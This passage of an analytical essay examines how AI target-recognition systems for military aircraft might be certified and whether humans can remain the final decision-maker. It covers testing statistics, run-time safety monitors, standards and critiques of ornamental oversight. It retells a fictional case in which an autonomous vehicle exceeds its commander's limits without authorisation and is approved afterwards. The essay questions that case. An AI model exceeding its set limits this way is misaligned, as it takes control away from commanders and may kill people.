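If the code offers so little evidence, one alternative is to treat the model as a sealed box and count its failures. The mathematics is simple. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, a clean run must be so long that it would happen at most 5 percent of the time if the probability were p:

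(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the answer is about 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
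| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

If each hour of operation counts as a trial, showing a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would need ten years to fly that many hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper, puts the target for catastrophic faults in civil avionics at around one in a billion. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Civil aviation relies on requirements and traceable code partly because testing on that scale is impossible, so losing traceability matters most for the most dangerous functions.

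Cummings's standard is much easier to meet because it compares the weapon with a person. If trained people misidentify one vehicle in 20 under certain conditions, 59 correct identifications in a row would be good evidence that the software does better under those conditions. This may be the strongest practical point for her proposal. Someone would still have to measure the human error rate, and the trials would have to resemble actual use and be independent, unlike 59 video frames of the same truck.

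The count of failure-free hours also applies only to the version tested. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces procure platforms over decades but the software on them must change within days or hours. A retrained recogniser is a new model, so its count restarts at zero unless engineers can show that the old results still apply. Even 100 aircraft flying day and night would take four months to reach 300,000 hours.

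Simulators can produce test hours faster, but Cummings warns against relying on them alone. She sorted California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. Half were probably due to false detections, in which the car braked for something that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33 percent followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which made up the remaining 17 percent. These shares do not show how often the cars crashed, and Cummings inferred many of the false detections from the type of collision. They still support her call for physical test ranges, since a simulator can contain only the problems its designers thought to include.

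### Narrowing what needs proof

Engineers can also reduce what they have to prove by certifying a model only for a defined operating domain. For the SA-22 recogniser, that domain might specify the camera's height and angle, the light, the weather and the kinds of camouflage. The developers would then need evidence only for those conditions, and the system would have to warn the operator when it was operating outside them. A warning about height or light is fairly easy to build. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of camouflage is harder, because the software would have to flag an object as unusual when it may not have detected the object at all.

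The data then need their own requirements. EASA suggests that regulators ask developers how they selected, labelled and protected their data, and whether the data are representative. Developers might have to include a minimum number of SA-22s on German trucks, for instance, and of civilian trucks with cranes. An auditor can check whether the data meet such a rule, which restores some of the traceability that training removes, but cannot confirm that the model learned the right lesson from the examples.

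A third approach, run-time assurance, leaves the complex component unverified and puts a simple, verified monitor beside it. The monitor checks each command the complex component proposes. If the command would break a safety limit, the monitor replaces it with one that engineers already know to be safe; otherwise the command goes through. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, because engineers can examine the monitor by conventional means.

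Their example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, which contains no machine learning. The unverifiable component is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It acts only after a pilot would normally have reacted, so it rarely interferes with a mission. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014, and by 2023 it was credited with saving 13 pilots, but it works only if pilots trust it enough to leave it on.

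The monitor can be simple because software can calculate the distance to the ground. In a weapon, a similar monitor could block a launch outside a permitted area or after a confirmation had expired, which would be a sound way to build the "box" that Koch wants around the automation. To check whether the truck by the wood is an SA-22, however, the monitor would have to be a second recogniser, with the same problems as the first. The monitor also needs a safe command to fall back on. Holding fire will usually do for an attack drone, but it may be the most dangerous option for a frigate with a missile approaching.

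### Standards in 2026

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is turning some of these ideas into a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running AI in aircraft, describes the standard's development process as W-shaped. Developers first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. The standard draws heavily on DO-178C for the conventional software around the model.

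The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 was cautious. It covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. It left out human factors and information security, both of which matter for weapons. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still listed the standard as under development. The committee aims to finish separate reports on human factors and information security by the end of 2026, according to the work programme listed by EUROCAE.

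The limit at level C is a serious problem for targeting. Civil levels reflect the danger to the aircraft and those on board, so a recogniser that mistakes a farmer's truck for an SA-22 might rank low because the drone would be unharmed. But under the US military's system-safety standard, as Hobbs and Li summarise it, a mishap that kills someone counts as catastrophic. If a wrong label could lead to a death, the equivalent civil level would be A, which the draft does not cover. Engineers might justify a lower level by counting the operator as an independent safeguard, but operators wanted certified software because they could not check its output themselves.

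EASA is writing the European rules that such a standard would help developers meet. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also opened a consultation on guidance for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and for advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

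These rules are for civil aviation, while military authorities approve combat aircraft. Hobbs and Li list the American military criteria, in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, beside the civil standards, and add that systems based on reinforcement learning still need their own criteria. Sofia and colleagues think defence can adopt many civilian methods but must first test them against an adversary. They set 2027–2029 as the period for demonstrating incremental certification, which would let an authority approve updates without repeating the whole process. The authorities are therefore still learning how to certify a recogniser.

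### Certifying the operator and the software together

Even full certification of the software would not show how well an operator performs with it. Suppose tests prove that a recogniser is wrong in 2 of 100 cases. An operator who catches both mistakes improves on it, but one who also rejects ten correct results may make the two together less accurate than the software alone. Hobbs and Li recall a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. Two amateurs won it with three fairly weak computers, having trained with the programs and learned their flaws. Separate ratings of the players and programs would not have predicted the result.

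Hobbs and Li treat safety as a property of the human-AI team. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough and advises regulators to ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

Supporters of certification can reply that authorities should certify the operator and the recogniser together. Testers could put trained operators in front of the recogniser, include cases in which it is wrong, and count the errors the operators miss. The formula is the same, so 299 correct decisions in a row would show an error rate below 1 percent. But 299 decisions by one alert operator reveal little about how a tired colleague would perform, so the trials would need many people in varied conditions. A major software update could mean repeating them.

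Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, uses "certification" to mean training and certifying the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons. He proposes a formal army qualification for them. Aviation regulators already license pilots as well as approve aircraft. An army licence could specify the software version and the conditions its holder trained in, and expire when either changed.

Cummings thinks that if tests show a weapon makes fewer mistakes by itself than with a person approving each shot, it would be more ethical for commanders to launch it without that approval. Fewer civilians might die. But certification would then replace the promise that a human makes the final decision on each attack, and people would have to exercise their judgement before the launch.

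## The case for moving human judgement to command and design

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University also want human judgement to come earlier, but for a different reason from Cummings. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they describe human approval of every lethal strike as a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a strike comes up for approval, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person few options. Requiring approval at each earlier step would restore the options but lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

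In the case of the vehicle by the wood, software has already chosen where the drone looks and which detection to list first, and the operator may have only seconds to respond. An officer who set the search area the evening before had hours to decide, with a map and a legal adviser. On this view, people have the most control when they set the objectives, areas, times and acceptable risks.

### Design as the main point of control

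Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes the case for design in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone then spot one. They have to judge it by its movements, its timing and its distance from known threats.

Santoro rejects the common view that only someone on the spot can weigh these cues. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill. To the objection that battles are too varied for any set of training data, he similarly replies that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably be too new for a hurried operator as well.

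The van case, like Koch's thresholds, involves a trade-off between missing attackers and killing civilians. Santoro wants this trade-off settled beforehand in doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure would each settle it differently. Operators would then watch the system's overall performance and step in if its pattern of attacks drifted from what they expected.

His argument applies to an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", such as someone looking at the same image as the software. A soldier who has just heard over the radio that the baker's white van is on its way knows more than that. A person can also hold fire because the scene makes no sense, while a recogniser may give a high score to an object unlike any it was trained on.

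Watching for drift also has a statistical limit. Suppose a weapon normally hits the wrong target in 2 percent of attacks, and a fault raises this to 10 percent. An operator who steps in after the second wrong strike would have about a 39 percent chance of missing the fault within 20 attacks. Odd detections, such as ten SA-22s in a supermarket car park, might reveal it sooner.

### Command instead of control

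*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the way armed forces lead people. Under mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army, commanders state their intent, which covers the purpose of a mission, its broad method and the result they want. Subordinates work out the details and may use their initiative within set limits.

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Under meaningful human command, a commander delegates a mission and the machine acts on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that control breaks down when the enemy jams the radio link or the fight moves too fast for the operator. Command can survive both, and armed forces already assign responsibility through it.

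They illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital and to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust slows it down, adding 2 to 3 percent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander later learns of the detour and approves.

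Hepworth and colleagues see this as the initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. In 2020, Robert Bunker had answered "yes and no" to whether machines could share understanding, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues use the story to change all four answers to "yes", though they agree with him that machines cannot take part in mutual trust. The story is weak evidence for these changes, since its writers decided what the vehicle could do.

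The detour also shows a disagreement within this position. As Deveraux reads the US directive on autonomy in weapons, a system that cannot finish its mission within its limits must ask an operator for guidance, and if it cannot reach one, it must return to base or destroy itself. The ambulance had a good reason to continue, because stopping might have killed the wounded soldier. But an armed drone that exceeded its limits in the same way might kill a family, and approving its decision afterwards would not undo the deaths.

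### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had used the same phrase, "advance control directive", for a stricter arrangement. She modelled it on the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they later cannot speak for themselves. Her directive would authorise in advance what a weapon may do while nobody can intervene.

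The commander would work through scenarios in a simulator with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a submarine drone's patrol, so that people could think about each decision. They would then write a directive setting out the permitted missions, conditions, risks and safety procedures, and who is responsible for each function. The commander would sign it before deployment. Once back in contact, the system would send a record of what it had done.

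For Devitt, the directive's validity depends partly on the quality of this preparation. A medical directive carries more weight if the patient has had repeated, well-informed conversations with experts. Likewise, a commander who received only selected facts could not take full moral responsibility for signing.

She admits that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. She replies that a machine can be restricted to a few functions and will keep following its directive. But that doesn't help when the directive does not cover the situation that arises. A relative or doctor can still interpret a patient's wishes at the bedside, but no one can do this for a drone that is out of contact. And unlike a patient, who makes choices about their own body, a commander signs a directive that affects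 people on the ground who have not agreed to it.

### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano want to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control, borrows its mathematics from signal processing. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which f is how quickly a behaviour changes. Lasting objectives and policy limits are at the low end, and quick reactions to local events are at the high end. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and its risks. If applying a weight means multiplying by it, the resulting behaviour is

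S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A weight of 1 would leave a behaviour unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 would reduce it to a fifth. This could work for something gradual, such as how far a drone strays from its route to look at a vehicle. But a missile launch either happens or it doesn't, so forbidding one requires a firm constraint. Speed is also a poor guide to danger, because chasing a truck and breaking off an attack when a child runs into the road are both quick reactions. Someone would still have to tell the software which quick reactions to encourage. Breaking Defense's account includes no worked example or test.

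A month earlier, Annett and Giordano (2026) had presented a more cautious version in *Losing the Loop*. It included compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and logs that others could audit. They also conceded that at higher levels of autonomy, human influence shrinks "at the moment it matters most". The checkpoints would restore some of that influence, but also the hurried approvals that the later article criticises.

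### The War College principles and a one-hour search

The principles that Deveraux proposed for the US Army War College in January 2026 are easier to write into a military order. He groups them under certification of the users, authority, restrictions and accountability. Authority over the most controversial weapons, those operating deep in enemy territory, might rest with a division or joint task force, while a brigade or battalion could approve the use of others. Staffs would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the system may go without human contact.

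Suppose a commander wants a drone to search for an SA-22 around the wood for one hour. The order might contain these terms, with invented numbers:

| What the commander fixes | What the drone does outside those terms |
|---|---|
| Area: 20 square kilometres, excluding the village | Turns back at the boundary, even if a target drives across it |
| Time: 14:00 to 15:00 | Starts no attack that would land after 15:00, then flies home |
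| Target: an SA-22, with a score of at least 98 percent and a matching radar signal | Sends images and asks the operator |
| Number of attacks: one | Reports any further vehicles and holds fire |
| Surroundings: no building, and no person outside the vehicle, within 200 metres | Holds fire, or diverts the weapon if someone approaches in time |
| Contact: a reply from the operator within the past five minutes | Holds fire, and returns to base after ten minutes of silence |

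The limits on area and time matter because a longer or wider search encounters more innocent vehicles. If 40 similar-looking trucks are in the area at the start, 20 more arrive every hour and the recogniser mislabels one in 200, the drone will mislabel an average of 0.3 trucks in the first hour and 0.6 in the first four hours. Doubling the area would double both figures. Deveraux describes an American search weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, that passed its tests but never entered service. According to Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, officials feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or mission time grew.

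At 14:20 the drone finds the vehicle at the edge of the wood, 150 metres from the farmhouse. It holds fire and requests a decision from the operator. At 14:30 the enemy jams the link, and ten minutes later the vehicle drives into an open field. A strike would now meet every term except the last. A machine with the initiative that Hepworth and colleagues describe might infer that the commander still wants the SA-22 destroyed, but under these terms the drone must return to base.

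The contact limit may be the most important of the six, because it stops the drone from attacking if nobody has been able to call it off for more than five minutes. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire at 14:30, a drone that had not received the news could not attack at 14:40. However, an enemy can also stop the attack by jamming the link.

### Can anyone judge proportionality in advance?

The law gives this position some support. According to *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but where is an open question. An article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog adds that the commander who authorises an attack, not the soldier who carries it out, is responsible for judging proportionality. Investigators would ask what a reasonable commander would have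 expected from the information available at the time.

But the duty continues after authorisation. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, as Bruun, Bo and Goussac explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They found that states disagree about how far in advance users can make the necessary judgements. People who launch an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, where or when it will attack.

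Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, draws the firmer conclusion that nobody can finish verifying a target at launch if the weapon picks the object after launch. Attackers have to do everything feasible to verify the particular object they will attack. A commander may know that every SA-22 is a military object without knowing whether the thing beside the wood is an SA-22 or a crane truck. The judgement of proportionality presupposes a military target, so nobody can complete that at launch either. Sari notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a different view, that the operator must complete the verification before launching the weapon.

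Commanders can avoid part of the problem by setting a stricter rule than the law does. If the drone may attack only where no civilian harm is expected, the expected harm cannot be excessive, even if the military advantage has fallen since the order. This could work at sea or in an empty desert. Near a village, the drone would have to rule out the possibility that someone was asleep in a barn, and a sufficiently strict rule would stop it from attacking almost anything. If the commander instead allowed some civilian harm, the drone would need to assess how much the SA-22 still mattered at 14:40. Commanders can therefore replace a judgement of proportionality with a cautious limit set in advance, but they cannot make that judgement for a situation they have not seen.

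### Who answers for the crane truck?

Suppose the drone destroys a crane truck and kills its driver. The designer had trained the recogniser on too few such trucks, the commander had accepted a score of 98 percent, and the operator had overlooked an earlier run of false detections, so each could blame the other two.

Santoro would hold everyone in the chain accountable, but to different degrees. Military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would extend this distinction to the people who design, buy and test AI. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be held more accountable than one who followed the rules in good faith. Devitt insists on tying each action to specific people, and suggests that senior commanders should understand every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues place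 accountability at the level of the whole military unit, which makes it harder to say who must explain the driver's death.

Written terms would help, because the designer could sign for the measured error rate, the commander for the threshold and area, and the operator for the checks during the flight. Deveraux would add compulsory investigations and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. But according to another article for the Modern War Institute, steps that each look permissible can add up to serious harm. Investigators might find that all three people had acted reasonably. That can happen after an ordinary accident too, but hundreds of drones may share the same faulty recogniser, so the mistake could recur before anyone reports it.

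### What "final" would come to mean

The commander who orders the search approves a type of target in a certain area for an hour, and the drone chooses the vehicle. The commander could still be called the final decision-maker, because the drone would not fly without the order. But when the FCAS minutes state that humans will always remain the decision-maker, most readers would expect a person to decide about that vehicle.

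Deveraux goes furthest in redefining the loop. He would include a weapon's design and planning in it, so that no weapon could be outside human control. An engineer could not use this definition as a requirement, because every weapon would meet it.

The other proposals do set limits that a weapon could break, but they too redefine the phrase, to mean that a human sets the terms of the final decision and the machine makes it. That may be the most anyone can promise when a missile is seconds away. But during a one-hour search with a working radio link, the order could also require the operator to confirm the vehicle, so that a human would still make the final decision in the ordinary sense.

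## The case that a final human decision is not enough

If the order for the one-hour search does require an operator to confirm the vehicle, a person again makes the final decision, but critics doubt how much this achieves. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision. Bode still wants people to decide about the use of force.

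Critics make three independent arguments: that the system already makes part of the operator's choice, that the arrangement puts blame on the wrong people, and that the principle is too general to guide engineers.

### Who makes the choice?

Bode uses "agency" to mean the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency becomes "distributed", because it arises from the interaction and belongs fully to neither side. The software only has to affect what happens for this to be true, for example by putting one truck at the top of a list and leaving another out. It does not have to want anything.

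Suppose 200 vehicles are around the wood, five of them SA-22s, and the operator spends 15 seconds on each marker. If the software marks every vehicle with a score above 50 percent, the operator sees 40 markers, including all five SA-22s, and needs ten minutes to check them. If it marks only scores above 90 percent, the operator sees six markers, four of them correct, and needs 90 seconds. The operator then never gets to decide about the fifth SA-22, so whoever chose the cut-off, perhaps a year earlier, has already made part of the operator's decision.

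The argument runs as follows:

1. People can choose only among the options they know of, using the information they have.
2. The system and its designers settle many of the options, much of the information and often the time available.
3. They can therefore steer the outcome while leaving the operator's power to approve untouched.
4. So the operator's approval does not show that the operator made the decision.

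The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. Commanders have always relied on maps, scouts and staff officers, and we still say that the commander decided. The argument needs some point at which influence becomes so strong that the choice is no longer the operator's. Bode offers a spectrum from human to machine agency and suggests that armed forces place their own practices on it, but she does not say where that point lies. Researchers could investigate this by showing operators the same scene twice, changing only the order of the list or the score. If the operators' answers often changed too, the display would be determining much of the decision.

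The critics' case is stronger when operators have only seconds to decide, or when several systems form a network. Suppose one program identifies a vehicle, a second locates it and a third determines which army owns it. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86 percent of the time. A commander who sees the resulting red symbol on a map may not know that it depends on three separate results, any of which could be wrong.

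Bode also questions the usual way of relieving operators, which is to give machines the tasks they do best and leave the rest to people. Koch's division of labour is similar. Bode objects that handing over a task changes the job that remains. Someone who used to search for vehicles now has to watch a machine search for them, and people are known to be bad at staying alert while monitoring something that usually works.

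### Where the blame goes

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so shield the system. This can happen without anyone planning it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the computers. One pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning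 started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun replacing these sensors because of icing, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish argues that the rules left nobody but the pilots to blame, though she does not deny that they made a fatal mistake. American regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident arises from the handover itself, the software has still worked as certified, so under these rules only the pilot can have failed.

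A certified recogniser could put a drone operator in the same position. If its certificate allows two errors in 100 and one of them is identifying a crane truck as a target, the software still meets its certificate, but the operator who confirmed the target has killed the truck's driver. This is another reason to certify the operator and the software together.

Senior officers may escape blame in the same way. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter by Filler published by a US defence institute in Hawaii, describes AI as a possible "moral car wash". Because scores and validation checks come between commanders and the killing, commanders experience it as authorised by the system rather than chosen by them. They can also claim that they did not know enough about the software. A junior operator could then be blamed for giving approval, while the software shielded senior officers.

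The argument assumes that people deserve blame only for what they could control, and that operators control less than the title "final decision-maker" suggests. If investigators and the public assign blame according to that title, it will shift blame from the people who designed, bought or ordered the system to an operator who could have done little.

The argument's weakest premise is that people will blame whoever holds the title of final decision-maker. Elish examines a few well-known accidents and writes about public perceptions, mainly in America, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had entered commands that triggered the fault, but investigators traced the fault to the software, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The accidents became public only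 after months of inquiry, so there was no early rush to blame the technicians.

Military practice also places some blame on commanders. Filler cites a US Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. Filler therefore thinks that institutions create gaps in accountability by choice or neglect, and that AI does not make such gaps unavoidable. A log of every step would help close them, but only if it records what the operator could see and how long they had to decide. A log that records only who pressed the button would make it easier to blame the operator.

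### What a principle leaves undecided

AI guidelines tend to share a few broad principles, such as transparency, fairness, privacy, responsibility and avoiding harm. This approach, called principlism, draws on medical ethics. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents for what they could offer software engineers. They note that programmers who know the usual principles still struggle to apply them, and that the principles can conflict and provide no way to decide which should prevail.

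The FCAS promise has the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer has to decide what a drone does when an operator does not respond to a detection within 30 seconds. It could hold fire, ask a second operator or treat the silence as consent. "Humans remain the decision-maker" rules out the last option but does not help to choose between the other two. Asking a second operator may prevent the target from escaping, but it gives another person more work, which conflicts with the aim of relieving operators. If nobody notices that this is a choice between values, a programmer will settle it by picking a default. Cheong and colleagues call the failure to notice the moral side of a decision "ethical fading", and they think it could happen when a reviewer sees only lines of code.

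The argument is that engineers need instructions that settle design choices, but a broad principle fits many incompatible designs, so someone must make the remaining choices. Adopting the principle therefore does not determine what gets built, and it may hide who made those choices.

This is hard to dispute, but the further conclusion that principles are useless to engineers is doubtful. Requirements usually start out general. "The aircraft must be safe" doesn't settle any design choice either, yet civil aviation has turned it into thousands of requirements that engineers can check. A principle can also rule out some designs immediately, as the FCAS promise rules out treating silence as consent. The criticism applies better to an organisation that publishes a principle without turning it into requirements.

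Cheong and colleagues also advise software teams to list the choices that an agent must refer to a person, to keep each piece of work small enough for a reviewer to read, and to record who approved what. Nobody has tested this advice with software teams, and it concerns programs that write code, not weapons. But an engineer could adapt it fairly directly, for instance by limiting how many targets an operator can approve with one click. Other concerns that Cheong and colleagues mention, such as practical wisdom, may never become requirements. Practical wisdom is close to the prudence that Koch wants soldiers to acquire through education.

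### Bans, limits and delays

These arguments support different remedies. If no design could give an operator a real choice in some situation, the obvious answer is to forbid using AI there. But a ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave much of the problem in place, because it would not cover systems in which a person approves every attack as a formality.

Limits on particular tasks would be more precise. Bode suggests that machine agency may matter less when software processes data than when it nominates targets. But one program can do both. A recogniser that sorts through hours of video and marks six vehicles has processed data and produced a list of possible targets.

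Another remedy is to slow the process, which would give operators more time but reduce the number of attacks. Suppose four operators each need six minutes to review a target, and two must agree on each one. They can handle 20 targets an hour. If the software proposes 60 an hour, the commander must let 40 wait or cut each review to two minutes.

A second reviewer also helps less than it seems, because two people who look at the same blurred image and the same score tend to miss the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of the software's mistakes, both will miss only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but sharing the same evidence is likely to raise that figure. The second reviewer should therefore have another source, such as a radar reading, and preferably not know what the first one decided.

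Delay is useless on a frigate when a missile is seconds away. Filler instead proposes "structural friction", which means thorough testing, legal review and clear limits before anyone switches the system on. This position is close to that of people who want to move human judgement to command and design.

### Strengthening human agency over a system's whole life

Bode's own remedy is the most detailed. She led the AutoPractices Project, which produced *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists in technology, law, politics and the armed forces. Its approach fits *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Opinio Juris, 2026), which argues that many risks come from interactions between systems, people and institutions, and so are not confined to any single phase of engineering.

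The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what the system will do in its context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. An operator with three seconds to respond can't deliberate, and even one with ten minutes can't affect how the system is used if a rejected target reappears on a colleague's screen. The definition also applies to designers, buyers and testers, because their decisions limit what operators can do later.

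The toolkit lists 54 practices, some of them repeated, over nine stages. The table gives a selection, with invented applications to the SA-22 recogniser.

| Stage | Practice | What it could mean for the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Set boundaries on use and decide how much information to display | It may search for vehicles but never for people |
| Development | Record gaps in the data, and offer several options without nudging | The manual warns that crane trucks are rare in the data; "attack", "look again" and "hold fire" get equal buttons |
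| Purchase | Check that the product meets the original aims, and involve users | Operators try it before anyone signs the contract |
| Testing | Commission independent audits and test whether users understand the display | Auditors may recommend not using it at all |
| Training | Practise cross-checking and dealing with failures | Some exercises contain confident but wrong labels |
| Use | Provide ways to slow down, override or switch off, and log the targeting process | A "black box" records what the operator saw |
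| Review | Compare results with the earlier risk assessment, and retest after updates | Investigators' findings go back to the developers |

Two of the practices are in tension because operators need enough information to judge the target but not so much that it overwhelms them. The toolkit recommends a balance but leaves the engineer to find it. It also warns testers against merely ticking off a checklist, but its 54 practices could easily be used that way.

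The toolkit relies on its participants' experience as evidence. It reports no trial in which operators who followed its practices caught more mistakes than others. Its developers acknowledge that poorer armed forces may lack the resources for some of the practices, and that involving users early is difficult when a force buys a finished product.

The participants included Hepworth and Assaad, who argue for command instead of direct control, so the two positions overlap. But the toolkit adds earlier controls while keeping the operator's power to intervene. This could become a legal requirement as well as good practice, since Bode (2026) told an informal UN meeting that sufficient human agency was emerging as a possible condition for complying with humanitarian law.

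### The risk of refusing AI

Critics of AI-supported decisions can make unaided human decisions look better than they are. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, point out that military staffs already make poor decisions under pressure. They have too much data and too little time, and their biases grow worse as the data increases. Groups also converge on a shared opinion, and people stay too close to the first suggestion they receive. In one example, aviators planning a helicopter mission get an initial list of good positions and then judge every later option against it.

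Meerveld and colleagues, of the Netherlands Defence Academy and Tilburg University, conclude that ignoring AI's ability to help would be "irresponsible and unethical" if it increased the risks to soldiers and civilians. They want AI to support people throughout planning and do not defend autonomous weapons. AI could, for example, analyse terrain, test competing hypotheses or detect when a decision-maker is overloaded.

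Filler worries that commanders will use machines to avoid responsibility, but makes a similar point. A commander who rejects a more precise system in favor of a slower, less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm and is morally responsible for it.

This reply is stronger against bans and delays than against the argument about agency, because a system can improve decisions while leaving the operator less to decide. The helicopter example even supports the critics, since a ranked list from software is also a first suggestion. Showing that people made mistakes before AI is also not enough. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, agrees in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that there were always bad intelligence officers, but says AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

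Meerveld and colleagues give examples of useful tools but do not measure whether these tools save lives. Whether they do depends partly on how many attacks the tools make possible. Suppose a staff working without software chooses the wrong target in 6 of 100 attacks, and software halves this to 3. Refusing the software would then mean three more mistaken attacks per 100. But if the software also lets the staff carry out 400 attacks in the time that 100 used to take, the number of mistaken attacks doubles from 6 to 12. The extra attacks might shorten the war or protect other people, so the higher total does not show whether the software saves lives overall. But a lower error rate alone is not enough to show that refusing the software would lead to more deaths.

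## Can the principle be written as requirements that can be tested?

Critics of the FCAS promise are right that it leaves most of a design to engineers. Boardman and McNeish write in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that a requirement must be unambiguous, checkable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. "The human takes the final decision" may be necessary, but people disagree about what it means, and no tester could use it to fail a system.

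Engineers and researchers have tried several ways to close this gap for military AI. Most set out whom to consult and in what order, but leave the numbers to each project.

### Starting from a checklist

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) comes from 52 experts, one of them from Airbus, whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. Their first version had 131 questions in seven chapters: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The final version followed in July 2020, with an online tool. A multidisciplinary team answers the questions to find gaps in the design.

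Azzano and colleagues identified eight uses of AI in FCAS, including mission planning, swarm flight and cheaper maintenance. They tried ALTAI on one of these, target recognition, using the chapters on transparency and accountability, and found about 90 percent of the questions fully applicable. They also wrote comments and recommendations for every question, which an engineer would probably find more useful than the percentage.

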